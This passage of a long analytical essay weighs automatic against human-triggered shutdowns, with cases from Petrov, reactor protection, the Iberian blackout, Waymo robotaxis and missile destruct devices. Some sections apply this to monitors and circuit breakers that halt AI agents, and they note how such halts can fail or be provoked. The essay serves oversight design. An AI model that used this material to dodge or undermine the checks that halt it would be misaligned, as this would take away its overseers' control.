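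An automatic trigger that acted on every alarm would have caused 10 false trips and no missed trips. The operators caused 2 false trips, avoiding 8 needless shutdowns, but missed 5 necessary ones. If a missed shutdown does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a needless one (8 ÷ 5), the operators did worse than the machine would have. Accounts of the 8 avoided shutdowns can't show whether the operators did better, because the comparison depends on human error rates, which researchers can measure only by counting the bad decisions too.

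Some operator errors also become famous, particularly when they cause disasters, so publicity doesn't always favour people. But if an officer had wrongly confirmed a nuclear attack and a full-scale war had followed, there might be nobody left to tell the story. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and he suggested that his decision wasn't typical. He told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night", and he believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack.

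Successful automatic shutdowns attract less attention. Few people remember that seventeen days before Howard's decision, during an earlier attempt to launch the same mission, the launch computers shut down all three of Challenger's engines on the pad because a coolant valve on one had closed too slowly during start-up. The fault was real, and the shutdown only delayed the flight.

### Who answers for the decision

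The argument from responsibility could still hold if people decided no better than machines. ICRC's *Expert meeting lethal autonomous weapons systems* states its central claim, that nobody can delegate moral responsibility for decisions to kill to a machine. For a shutdown trigger, the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a weapon kills someone because it did not stop when it should have, somebody ought to answer for the death.
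2. A machine cannot answer for it, because a machine cannot justify itself or bear a punishment.
3. A person can answer for an outcome only if that person could foresee and control it.
4. When an automatic trigger decides whether to stop the weapon, nobody foresees or controls the particular outcome.
5. Nobody can then answer for the death, so a person should make the decision.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can answer for a harm. The usual reply is that whoever set the threshold can answer for it. That person may not have foreseen the particular death, but could foresee the kinds of mistake the threshold would allow and chose that threshold anyway. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for its missing controls, although nobody at Knight had decided to send the millions of unwanted orders.

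The ICRC's own legal analysis supports this reply. Under that analysis, commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must assess every possible strike at that point and ensure that all of them will be lawful, whatever triggers them. If commanders can be responsible for strikes they cannot individually predict, they can also be responsible for a threshold that fails to prevent one. They may even deserve more blame than an operator with four seconds and a misleading screen, because they have time to take advice and run tests before setting the threshold.

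The reply works only if the person who set the threshold could understand what the trigger would do, and the ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. Responsibility can also be spread too thinly, which the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls "diffusion of moral responsibility". A supplier may write the software, an official may approve it and a commander may choose the setting, and each can blame the others. Requiring one named person to sign for the threshold would help, but the signature would not end the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, because the ICRC says instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.

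Making a person responsible does not necessarily improve the decision. Petrov said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on. By calling it false, he took on the whole risk of being wrong, and he later received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. An operator who faces blame only for overruling the machine has a strong reason to agree with it, so requiring a human decision in that case identifies who made the decision but adds little judgement.

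The argument for a human decision is also stronger for firing a weapon than for stopping one. An automatic device that fires may kill somebody whom no person chose to kill, whereas one that ends an attack usually spares people. This helps explain why the ICRC can accept weapons that neutralise themselves. The exception is a weapon that is defending people when it stops. If they die as a result, whoever chose stopping as the safe state must be held accountable for their deaths.

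## The case for dividing the decision between machine and human

On Challenger, the engine computer could shut an engine down, but flight controllers could switch its temperature limits off. Most working systems divide the decision in a similar way, because designers want both the machine's speed and a person who understands the situation. They then have to choose what the system does if the person doesn't respond. A supervisor may be silent because she agrees with the machine's decision, or because she is asleep, busy with another alarm or cut off by a broken radio link, and the machine usually can't distinguish these cases.

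### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer that acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. Four levels from the middle of the scale matter most for a shutdown:

1. The machine advises the person to stop the system.
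2. The machine stops the system if the person approves.
3. The machine stops the system unless the person vetoes the stop within a set time.
4. The machine stops the system and then reports what it did.

If the machine only advises or waits for approval, the system keeps running when the supervisor doesn't respond, and the resulting error is a missed trip. If the machine stops the system unless vetoed, or stops it first and reports afterwards, the system stops without a response, and the resulting error is a false trip. Approval and veto are adjacent on the scale, and their screens might look almost the same, with one message and one button. But if a designer moves from approval to veto, an inattentive supervisor will cause false trips instead of missed ones.

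The effect of a human veto also depends on what the machine will do if no one objects. If the operator doesn't respond, a drone that stops unless vetoed will shut down as a precaution, while a weapon that fires unless vetoed will attack without anyone having explicitly approved it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and almost manual at another. Knight Capital's computers collected evidence of their own fault and sent it to staff in 97 emails, but the staff had to work out what the emails meant.

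*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation when they have to step in. But Jamieson and Skraaning accept a critic's point that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are more useful for specifying what a design does than for predicting how well its users will perform.

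### Reactor protection

Nuclear plants divide the decision by how far the danger has developed. In an example from ONR, a "High" alarm warns of an undesirable trend that the operator can correct while the plant is still within its normal operating range. A "High High" alarm means a fault has taken the plant outside that range. A safety system then acts automatically, and the operator learns from the alarm what the system has done.

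The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a rule much like ONR's. It advises designers of new plants to make operator action unnecessary for the first 30 minutes of an accident within the design basis. The equipment has to be large enough to make this possible. For example, a plant might need to store enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply during that time.

Regulators differ on when to start counting the time. Western European regulators jointly count from the event that starts the accident, but ONR counts from when the control room receives an indication of it. ONR cites IAEA guidance that suggests 60 minutes for work out in the plant, where somebody may have to walk to a valve.

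The rule can exclude a plan that would probably have worked. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and plan a response, then 5 minutes to carry it out, so they would probably finish 17 minutes after the first indication. Under ONR's method, however, the safety case can't assume that they start acting before minute 30, which means they finish at minute 35. If the safety system must start by minute 33, the design fails, and the designer has to automate the action or gain time another way, perhaps with a bigger tank. The 18 minutes between minute 12, when the operators should be ready to act, and minute 30 are a margin in case the crew is more confused than the designer expected. If the crew needed 40 minutes to understand the fault, the safety case would have to assume that they start acting at minute 40.

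During the half-hour, operators may still start a safety system early. The IAEA wants their signal to enter as close as practicable to the equipment that performs the action, so fewer failed parts can block it. ONR says the design should not prevent operators from restoring an automatic system that has failed. Either the machine or the person can stop the reactor, but the person can't overrule the machine to keep the reactor running.

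Suppose, for illustration, that the machine detects 99% of real dangers, operators recognise 70%, and their failures are independent. If either can stop the reactor, a danger gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% of cases. If the machine needs the operator's approval, both must recognise the danger, so the reactor stops in only 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 69% of cases and about 31% of dangers get through. Requiring approval prevents many unnecessary shutdowns, but in a reactor the harm from missed dangers would far outweigh that benefit.

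The 0.3% figure is optimistic, because one bad sensor can mislead both the machine and the person reading its display. A single fault can also disable several parts of the protection system that are meant to back each other up. The IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) covers separate equipment that can still act after such a common cause failure.

A person should decide when to restart. The IAEA says that once the protection system has begun an action, it should complete that action even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal. The equipment should then stay in its new state until an operator deliberately changes it. With an automatic stop and a human restart, the plant stays shut down after a false trip until someone restarts it. The lost electricity costs money, but the shutdown is safe as long as cooling continues.

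A company could run AI agents in the same way, letting a program halt an agent but requiring an employee to read the agent's log before restarting it. For most office tasks, a false trip would only cause a delay. It would be more serious if the agent had deleted the old copy of a database but not yet written the new one.

### Veto windows and the dead man's handle

A veto window makes a false trip less likely when somebody is normally watching. If the agent that has to e-mail 20,000 customers about a safety recall exceeded its limit, it could alert a supervisor and stop only if she didn't cancel the shutdown within ten minutes. If she was at lunch, the agent would stop and customers would get their warning late.

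The system keeps running while the window is open, so any real danger continues. An agent that sends 6,000 e-mails an hour would send another 1,000 during a ten-minute window. The window must also fit within the time available for a decision. The quarry truck had 5.5 seconds left, so with any longer window, the truck would be lost if the supervisor didn't respond.

On a train, a dead man's handle leaves the ordinary decision to stop to the driver and is meant to stop the train automatically if the driver collapses. The driver has to keep holding down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. A driver whose foot slips therefore stops the train by mistake. The device can also miss a real emergency because it detects only pressure, not attention. A daydreaming driver can keep the pedal down, and so may one who collapses onto it.

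Remote systems can use a regular radio signal instead of a pedal. With this design, the motors of the Goodwood drone, whose kill switch failed, would have run only while the drone kept receiving the signal. That would have guarded against a lost link, but a moment's interference could have dropped the 95 kg drone on the guests. Designers can make the system wait out short gaps or choose a milder response, such as the holding pattern that the drone from Lydd flew. A weapon that nobody is watching can use a timer instead, as in mines that deactivate themselves after a set period.

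An AI agent's permission to act could likewise expire every hour unless an employee renewed it. If she renewed it out of habit, the renewal would show that she was at her desk but not that she had checked the agent's work.

### Slowing down before stopping

A system can also slow down in stages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for future networks in which many AI agents trade with one another and delegate work to one another. Monitors would watch for signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. A breaker might first raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents could use a service. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity across the network.

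If nobody responds to the early warnings, the breaker can keep tightening its limits. A false alarm then only slows the system at first, so designers can set a sensitive threshold. But when harm happens quickly, slowing the system instead of stopping it can result in a missed trip. If an agent is deleting 1,000 files a minute and the breaker cuts its speed by 90% for five minutes before pausing it, the agent still deletes 500 files in those five minutes.

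After a halt, Tomašev and colleagues would allow full operation only once someone or something had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. If people did this work, they could easily fall behind. For example, forty halts a day at half an hour each would take 20 hours, more than two analysts could cover in eight-hour shifts. The network would stay slow, or the analysts would start approving restarts with little thought. An overseer would also have to track any work a stopped agent had passed to other agents, since they might continue it. The proposal is a design argument about a network that does not yet exist, so it has no field results.

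Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people avoid emergency stops because stopping may be expensive and restarting slow. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. He wants systems to offer "intervenability", which includes a cheap, temporary way to interrupt them.

His example is the automatic braking system in a truck. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers turn it off and forget to turn it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspended the system for a preset time, after which it would switch back on and alert the driver. The truck could also record each use. If drivers pressed the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer would know that the braking rule needed changing.

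This works well for the truck because the driver is suspending a safety device, so the protection returns if the driver doesn't respond. Reactors have a similar arrangement. Operators starting a reactor must bypass the trip that shuts it down at low power, or it would never get past low power. According to the IAEA, if the conditions for a bypass no longer hold, the protection system should automatically remove it, put the plant into a state where the bypass is allowed, or start protective action.

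Automatic resumption is riskier when the person has paused the dangerous machine itself. Herrmann also describes a driver who pauses automatic parking while a group of preschool children walks past. If the car resumed after 20 seconds and a child had turned back, a driver who did nothing would cause a missed trip. The car would be safer if it waited for the driver to restart it, as a reactor does, provided that restarting took only one button press.

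Herrmann's argument is also about design. He derived his classification of interventions from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and he ran no experiment. He notes that no empirical studies have yet established what an intervention interface requires. People would plausibly stop systems sooner if pausing them were easier, but he doesn't measure whether they do.

### Windows too short to use

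Critics object that a short veto window can make a person answerable for a decision the machine really made. The problem is older than AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said automation creates jobs with a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do". *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

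In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group ARI, Jacqueline Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen identifies a hostile boat with 94% confidence. She has time to read the number but not to ask what the other 6% might be. She authorises the strike, and the system logs her approval. A shutdown with a two-second veto window would create a similar record. If the machine wrongly stopped a drone over a crowd, the log would show that the supervisor had a chance to cancel but didn't.

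Viteznik proposes guaranteeing more time by requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences against incoming rockets and shells. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds.

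Five seconds may still be too little time to judge a target. A driver who looks up can see the road, but the naval officer would have to compare satellite images with radio signals. In Viteznik's example, a Patriot air-defence operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit a friendly Tornado aircraft, and she concedes that her rule might not have prevented the strike. She also argues against much longer delays, citing research in which position data about ten seconds out of date made it harder to identify forces correctly. But that research shows the harm done by outdated information, which is different from the harm done by taking ten seconds to think.

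Her rule is also easier to apply to firing than to stopping. A five-second veto window delays an attack, but on a shutdown it lets the danger continue. In the quarry, that window would leave a margin of only half a second.

Reactor designers instead stop relying on the person. ONR says that if a safety case can't support its claims about what operators will do, the company should change those claims, or change the plant or how it runs so that the safety case no longer needs them. For a veto window, the company should test whether supervisors can recognise and cancel a mistaken stop in the time available. If they can't, it should describe the trigger as automatic and hold whoever chose its threshold responsible. It could still fit a cancel button in case a supervisor is looking, but if she doesn't press it within two seconds, an investigator should not treat that as her decision to allow the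 stop.

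## The case for keeping the system running

Some military planners and engineers argue that stopping certain systems is more dangerous than letting them run, in which case even a well-designed veto window is little help. They also see the shutdown mechanism itself as a weakness, since a fault or an enemy can trigger it. They would rather focus on keeping the system working, even if badly, until the trouble has passed.

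### Systems without a safe state

A quarry truck can reach a safe state by stopping well back from the edge, but an airliner at 10,000 metres has to fly on to a runway to reach one. That may take an hour, and whatever the airliner needs during that time has to keep working.

A system can also have a safe state in some situations and not in others. A warship's crew can safely switch off its missile defences in harbour, but not while a missile is approaching. Leaving them on is dangerous too, since automated defences can hit friendly aircraft, as a Patriot battery did when it hit a Tornado jet. Once an attack has begun, the crew has no safe option and has to compare the risks of leaving the defences on and switching them off.

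Sometimes designers can create a safe state. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the head of the US Air Force described a "Fail Safe" concept for nuclear bombers. The bombers could take off on a warning, but they would turn back unless someone specifically ordered them to continue to their targets. The same rule wouldn't work for a ballistic missile, because it can't turn back.

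### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two unaffected countries, Austria and Hungary. The panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe a collapse in which generators protected themselves and worsened conditions for the rest of the grid.

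The voltage on a power grid has to stay within a certain range. Generators can help hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but affects the voltage. They also have automatic triggers that disconnect them when the voltage rises high enough to damage equipment. Disconnecting keeps the generator safe, but it raises the grid's voltage further, because the generator stops absorbing reactive power and the transmission lines carry less electricity. The higher voltage can then cause other generators to disconnect.

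At 12:32:57, wind and solar plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Spain lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that, bringing the total to about 2,000 megawatts. By 12:33:21, the lines connecting Spain to the French and Moroccan grids had disconnected too.

The triggers left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's upper limit was 420. According to *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Meyer-Tien), generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which was at most 5 kilovolts, or about 1%, above Spain's limit. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already asked for a review of settings to prevent "incorrect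 disconnections". It had an interest in drawing attention to the generators' mistakes, but the ENTSO-E panel also recommended changes to the settings.

None of this proves that keeping the generators connected would have prevented the blackout. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish why most of the generators in the 928-megawatt group tripped. ENTSO-E blames a combination of factors, including power stations that did too little to control the voltage and renewable plants that could not respond to it. Removing the triggers would also have been dangerous, because high voltage can damage generators, and damaged generators can't help restart a grid.

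People were too slow to stop the cascade. Spain uses shunt reactors to lower the voltage, but staff switch them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The voltage had been swinging since 10:30, which gave staff two hours of warning, but only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Keeping the grid running would have taken more automation, of a kind that corrects the voltage instead of disconnecting the generator.

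The grid also had an automatic last defence, which cuts off some customers to save the supply to the rest. It operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little power, but here the voltage was too high, and cutting off customers makes the lines carry even less electricity, which raises the voltage further. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind and now recommends that these defences account for fast voltage changes.

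During the Iberian blackout, most generators reached their safe state within seconds, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the number of people left without electricity at nearly 60 million. Restoring the supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

### Stalled robotaxis

Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on where it has stopped. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

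Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm an uncertain choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many lights had failed that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

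Suppose ten employees each answer one request a minute, and requests arrive from 30 cars a minute for ten minutes. By then, 200 of the 300 cars are still in the queue, and the last will wait another 20 minutes even if no more requests arrive. Ten employees might be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times and in different places, but a power cut makes their requests arrive together.

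Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution. Cars needed approval to move, so a car that got no answer stayed where it was. Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer stalled cars, but a car that misjudges a junction will also be less likely to request confirmation. Waymo's post gives the number of successful crossings but not how many cars stalled or for how long, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

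Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order, according to a post from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate problem.

A larger emergency would make these problems more serious. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays and does not mention the networks, but a car that can't reach its operator can't get permission to move, however many staff are on duty. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness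 During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

Safety officers can destroy a test missile that goes off course, but American nuclear missiles on duty carry no device that would allow this. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to add one. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), he pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to destroy or disarm a nuclear weapon involved in an accident. He argued that neither could keep the promise for a missile in flight without a way to send it a command.

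In his design, sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorized, the people with the authority to order launches could send a coded signal by satellite to destroy the warheads. The radio equipment would be simple, and he calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough.

Choosing the safe state was harder. The cheapest method was to disarm the warhead and let it fall, but the country in its path would still see a missile coming and might fire back. Frankel therefore wanted to destroy the warheads high above the Earth in a way the other side could observe. A conventional explosion might look like a trick, so one of his options was a very small nuclear explosion, which satellites could detect by its X-rays.

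The armed forces objected that an enemy might learn to use the command to disable missiles in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) cites a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, in which General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, warns that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. Strategic Air Command refused to put the devices on its operational missiles. In February 1990, the Los Angeles Times article *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* reported that the Air Force and Navy still held this view. The objection is stronger for nuclear weapons than for most others because they are meant to deter, and an enemy that merely believed it had the codes might be less afraid to attack.

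Frankel replied that an enemy could not realistically guess the codes. Each would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, giving about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible combinations. If the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess would be about 1 in 43 million. Theft was a more serious worry, so he suggested keeping different missiles' codes in different places. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, they could also send a "disable code" that permanently switched off the missiles' destruct system.

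This last safeguard has a gap, because Frankel would not use the disable code straight away if leaders had launched on a warning that might be false. He counted it as an advantage of his system that they would have about 20 more minutes to find out, and could destroy the missiles if the warning was wrong. But if the warning was right, the enemy could use stolen codes during those minutes. Leaders might also launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel acknowledged the argument that a president might "play chicken" in this way but considered it unrealistic.

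A fault in the device could be as damaging as a theft. The retired submarine commanders Frankel consulted worried mainly that the device would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. Whether the device is worth having depends on how likely an accidental or unauthorised launch is, compared with the chance that a thief or a fault disables missiles their owners need. Frankel thought that an unauthorised launch may have been about as likely as an authorised one during the Cold War, but there are too few cases to test this.

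Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted the Pentagon to overrule the services' rejection of destruct devices. An official committee then studied five kinds. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), there is very little public information about what it recommended on them, although the Navy did adopt coded locks, which the committee had also studied and which prevent unauthorised launches. Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that recalling a missile was still impossible. They argue that modern encryption answers the old objection, particularly if crews set the codes just before launch. Setting them that late would help against a spy who had stolen codes earlier, but less against one who had tampered with the electronics, and they concede that their proposal assumes no such tampering.

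### Provoking a shutdown

An enemy who wants to misuse Frankel's system needs the code, because the missile keeps flying if it receives no signal. Many drones instead stop what they are doing when they lose their operator's signal, so an enemy only has to jam that signal to defeat them.

Suppose an army has 50 patrol drones, each of which loses its link on 2% of flights and then lands. If all 50 fly, about one will land early. The army may reasonably accept that to avoid ever having an uncontrolled drone in the air. But if an enemy jams the whole area, all 50 land at the moment the enemy has chosen. The 2% rate measured in training is almost useless for predicting this. The same is true of any trigger that someone can set off deliberately, because its false trips no longer happen at random.

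If the drone continues its mission after losing contact, jamming no longer stops it, which is one reason for the interest in autonomous drones in Ukraine. But then its operator can't stop it from attacking either, at the time when information is worst. The army could let the drone keep flying and observing without a link, but not fire. The enemy could then still prevent it from attacking by jamming it, which may be unacceptable if the drone is defending people.

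The Air Force accepted a similar weakness when it told its bombers to turn back unless they received an order to attack. An enemy could have sent them home by blocking that order. But bombers take hours to reach a distant target, so commanders could keep trying to get through, and a mistaken attack would have done enormous harm.

Attackers could make AI agents shut down without using a radio. If a shop pauses all its customer-service agents when complaints pass a certain number, a rival could send enough complaints to trigger the pause. The shop could wait for the complaints to stop, but a hospital or bank that depends on an AI service might not be able to.

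### Making it less dangerous to stop

Critics of the keep-running position reply that most of these problems come from crude ways of stopping. Their best evidence is the robotaxis. Later in the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Cars that had blocked traffic when they froze in the street did much less harm at the kerb. A car that can't determine whether to cross a junction may still be able to park before it, and if so, it can get out of the way without a person's approval. Frankel suggested something similar for cruise missiles. Because they can steer, a command could send one towards an empty stretch of ocean and make it climb so that others could see it.

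The blackout in Spain is weaker evidence for staggering a fleet's shutdowns than it appears. The disconnections there were already spread over about 20 seconds, and each one put more strain on the remaining generators. A longer gap would have helped only if a person or a machine had used it to bring the voltage down. Moving cars in waves worked for Waymo under easier conditions, since removing one parked car makes it easier to move the next. In the Flash Crash, pausing everyone together was better than letting firms withdraw one by one. Before choosing between staggered and simultaneous shutdowns, a designer needs to know whether one machine's shutdown makes things harder for the others.

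The blackout gives mixed support for reducing a system's activity in stages. ENTSO-E wants generators to adjust to the voltage continuously, which would deal with many disturbances before anything had to disconnect. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists rapid cuts in output among the causes of the collapse, so even partial reductions can do harm if many plants make them quickly. Cutting off some customers to save the rest was also a staged response, and it failed because its designers had planned for a different danger.

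Authentication, which means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it, is the main defence against stolen or forged commands. It would not have helped in Spain or San Francisco, where nobody forged anything, and it can't protect a drone that stops when it receives no signal. It can also make a genuine shutdown harder. If five centres each hold a piece of a missile's destruct code and all five pieces are needed, a thief has to rob every centre, but if any one centre is lost, the owner can't stop the missile. Frankel's solution was to require only some of the pieces. If any three were enough, the owner could lose two centres and still send the command, but a thief would need to rob only three.

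## How well people decide to stop a system under stress

The people who hold the pieces of a missile's destruct code may have to decide within minutes, on a doubtful warning, whether to use them. Stopping a system takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, deciding whether to stop the system, and acting. Noticing an alarm may take a second, but understanding it can take far longer because several faults can set off the same alarm. A supervisor who understands the fault may still put off the decision, since stopping can be expensive. Researchers have measured noticing and acting fairly well, but they know much less about the two steps in between.

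### Taking over from a self-driving car

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

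In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. Part of the difference could be because companies' test drivers know they may have to intervene. Many of the other studies also used simulators, which may not reproduce how people behave on a real road.

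Traffic can delay drivers more than distraction does when they have to take back control of a car. In one experiment, young drivers on a quiet road took 2.58 seconds when doing nothing else and 2.76 seconds when talking on the phone. In heavy traffic, even undistracted drivers took 3.52 seconds. Other studies found that the time drivers need to get their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, so drivers in traffic probably spend the extra time working out where the other cars are. Tasks more absorbing than a phone call tend to cause longer delays.

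Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. In one study, they took 2.10 seconds on average with 5 seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds with 7. The faster takeovers were not better, because drivers in a hurry tend to overreact. Beyond a certain point, extra warning stops improving safety, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues calculate that the warning times researchers recommend are, on average, about 6 seconds longer than the takeover itself.

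An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In an experiment with a 10-second warning, the median driver took 3.5 seconds to respond, but times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. The supervisor of the quarry truck had 5.5 seconds, which would have left the median driver 2 seconds to spare but would have been too short for the slowest driver to save the truck.

Drivers' takeover times are probably close to the minimum time a person would need to trigger a shutdown. A supervisor with a kill switch has to decide whether the alarm is real and whether stopping would do more harm than carrying on. A driver doesn't have to decide either, because the car has already determined that the driver must take over.

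### Estimating errors in a control room

Nuclear engineers need a number for how often operators will misunderstand a fault. One widely used way to estimate it is SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the current version in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. The analyst starts with a base probability of error, 0.01 for diagnosing a fault and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including stress, available time, training and the quality of the instruments. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the multipliers. Those for diagnosis include:

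| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| No written procedure | 50 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 |

For a crew under extreme stress with barely adequate time, the estimated chance of misdiagnosing the fault is 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5. With extra time, the same crew's estimate falls to 0.01 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Under this method, giving frightened people more time reduces the estimated risk far more than calming them down. The lack of a written procedure also raises the estimate to 0.5, even for a calm crew with normal time. Knight Capital's staff were in roughly that position, since they had no instructions on when to disconnect their program.

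Multiplication breaks down when conditions are bad enough. Adding misleading instruments to the stressed crew's problems gives 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where p is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = pM ÷ (p(M − 1) + 1)

In this case that is 25 ÷ 25.99, or about 0.96.

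These figures look more precise than they are. Blackman helped develop SPAR-H, and he and Boring trace many of its multipliers to THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates. The factor of 10 for barely adequate time, for instance, comes from THERP's estimates for diagnosing a fault within 20 minutes rather than 30. But THERP relies heavily on judgement and notes how little data existed on extreme stress, partly because putting people through it for research would be unethical. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error rate of 0.25, five times SPAR-H's figure of 0.05.

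SPAR-H's developers used expert judgement where THERP had no suitable number. For a missing procedure, they multiplied the error rate by 10 in the 1995 version and by 50 in the later versions, although the THERP entry they had consulted suggested a factor of only 2. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the conditions may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. Having too little time is itself stressful, so multiplying by both 5 and 10 may count part of the same effect twice.

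The 0.5 is best read as experts' warning that a crew in this position would be unreliable, not as a failure rate measured by watching such crews. An international study for the NRC has since tested the predictions of several such methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that the agency's staff developed.

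### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether a signal to close it had been sent.

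President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its 1979 report describes how, about two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that helps control the system's pressure, and concluded that the system had plenty of water. Their training had also taught them never to let the tank fill up. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

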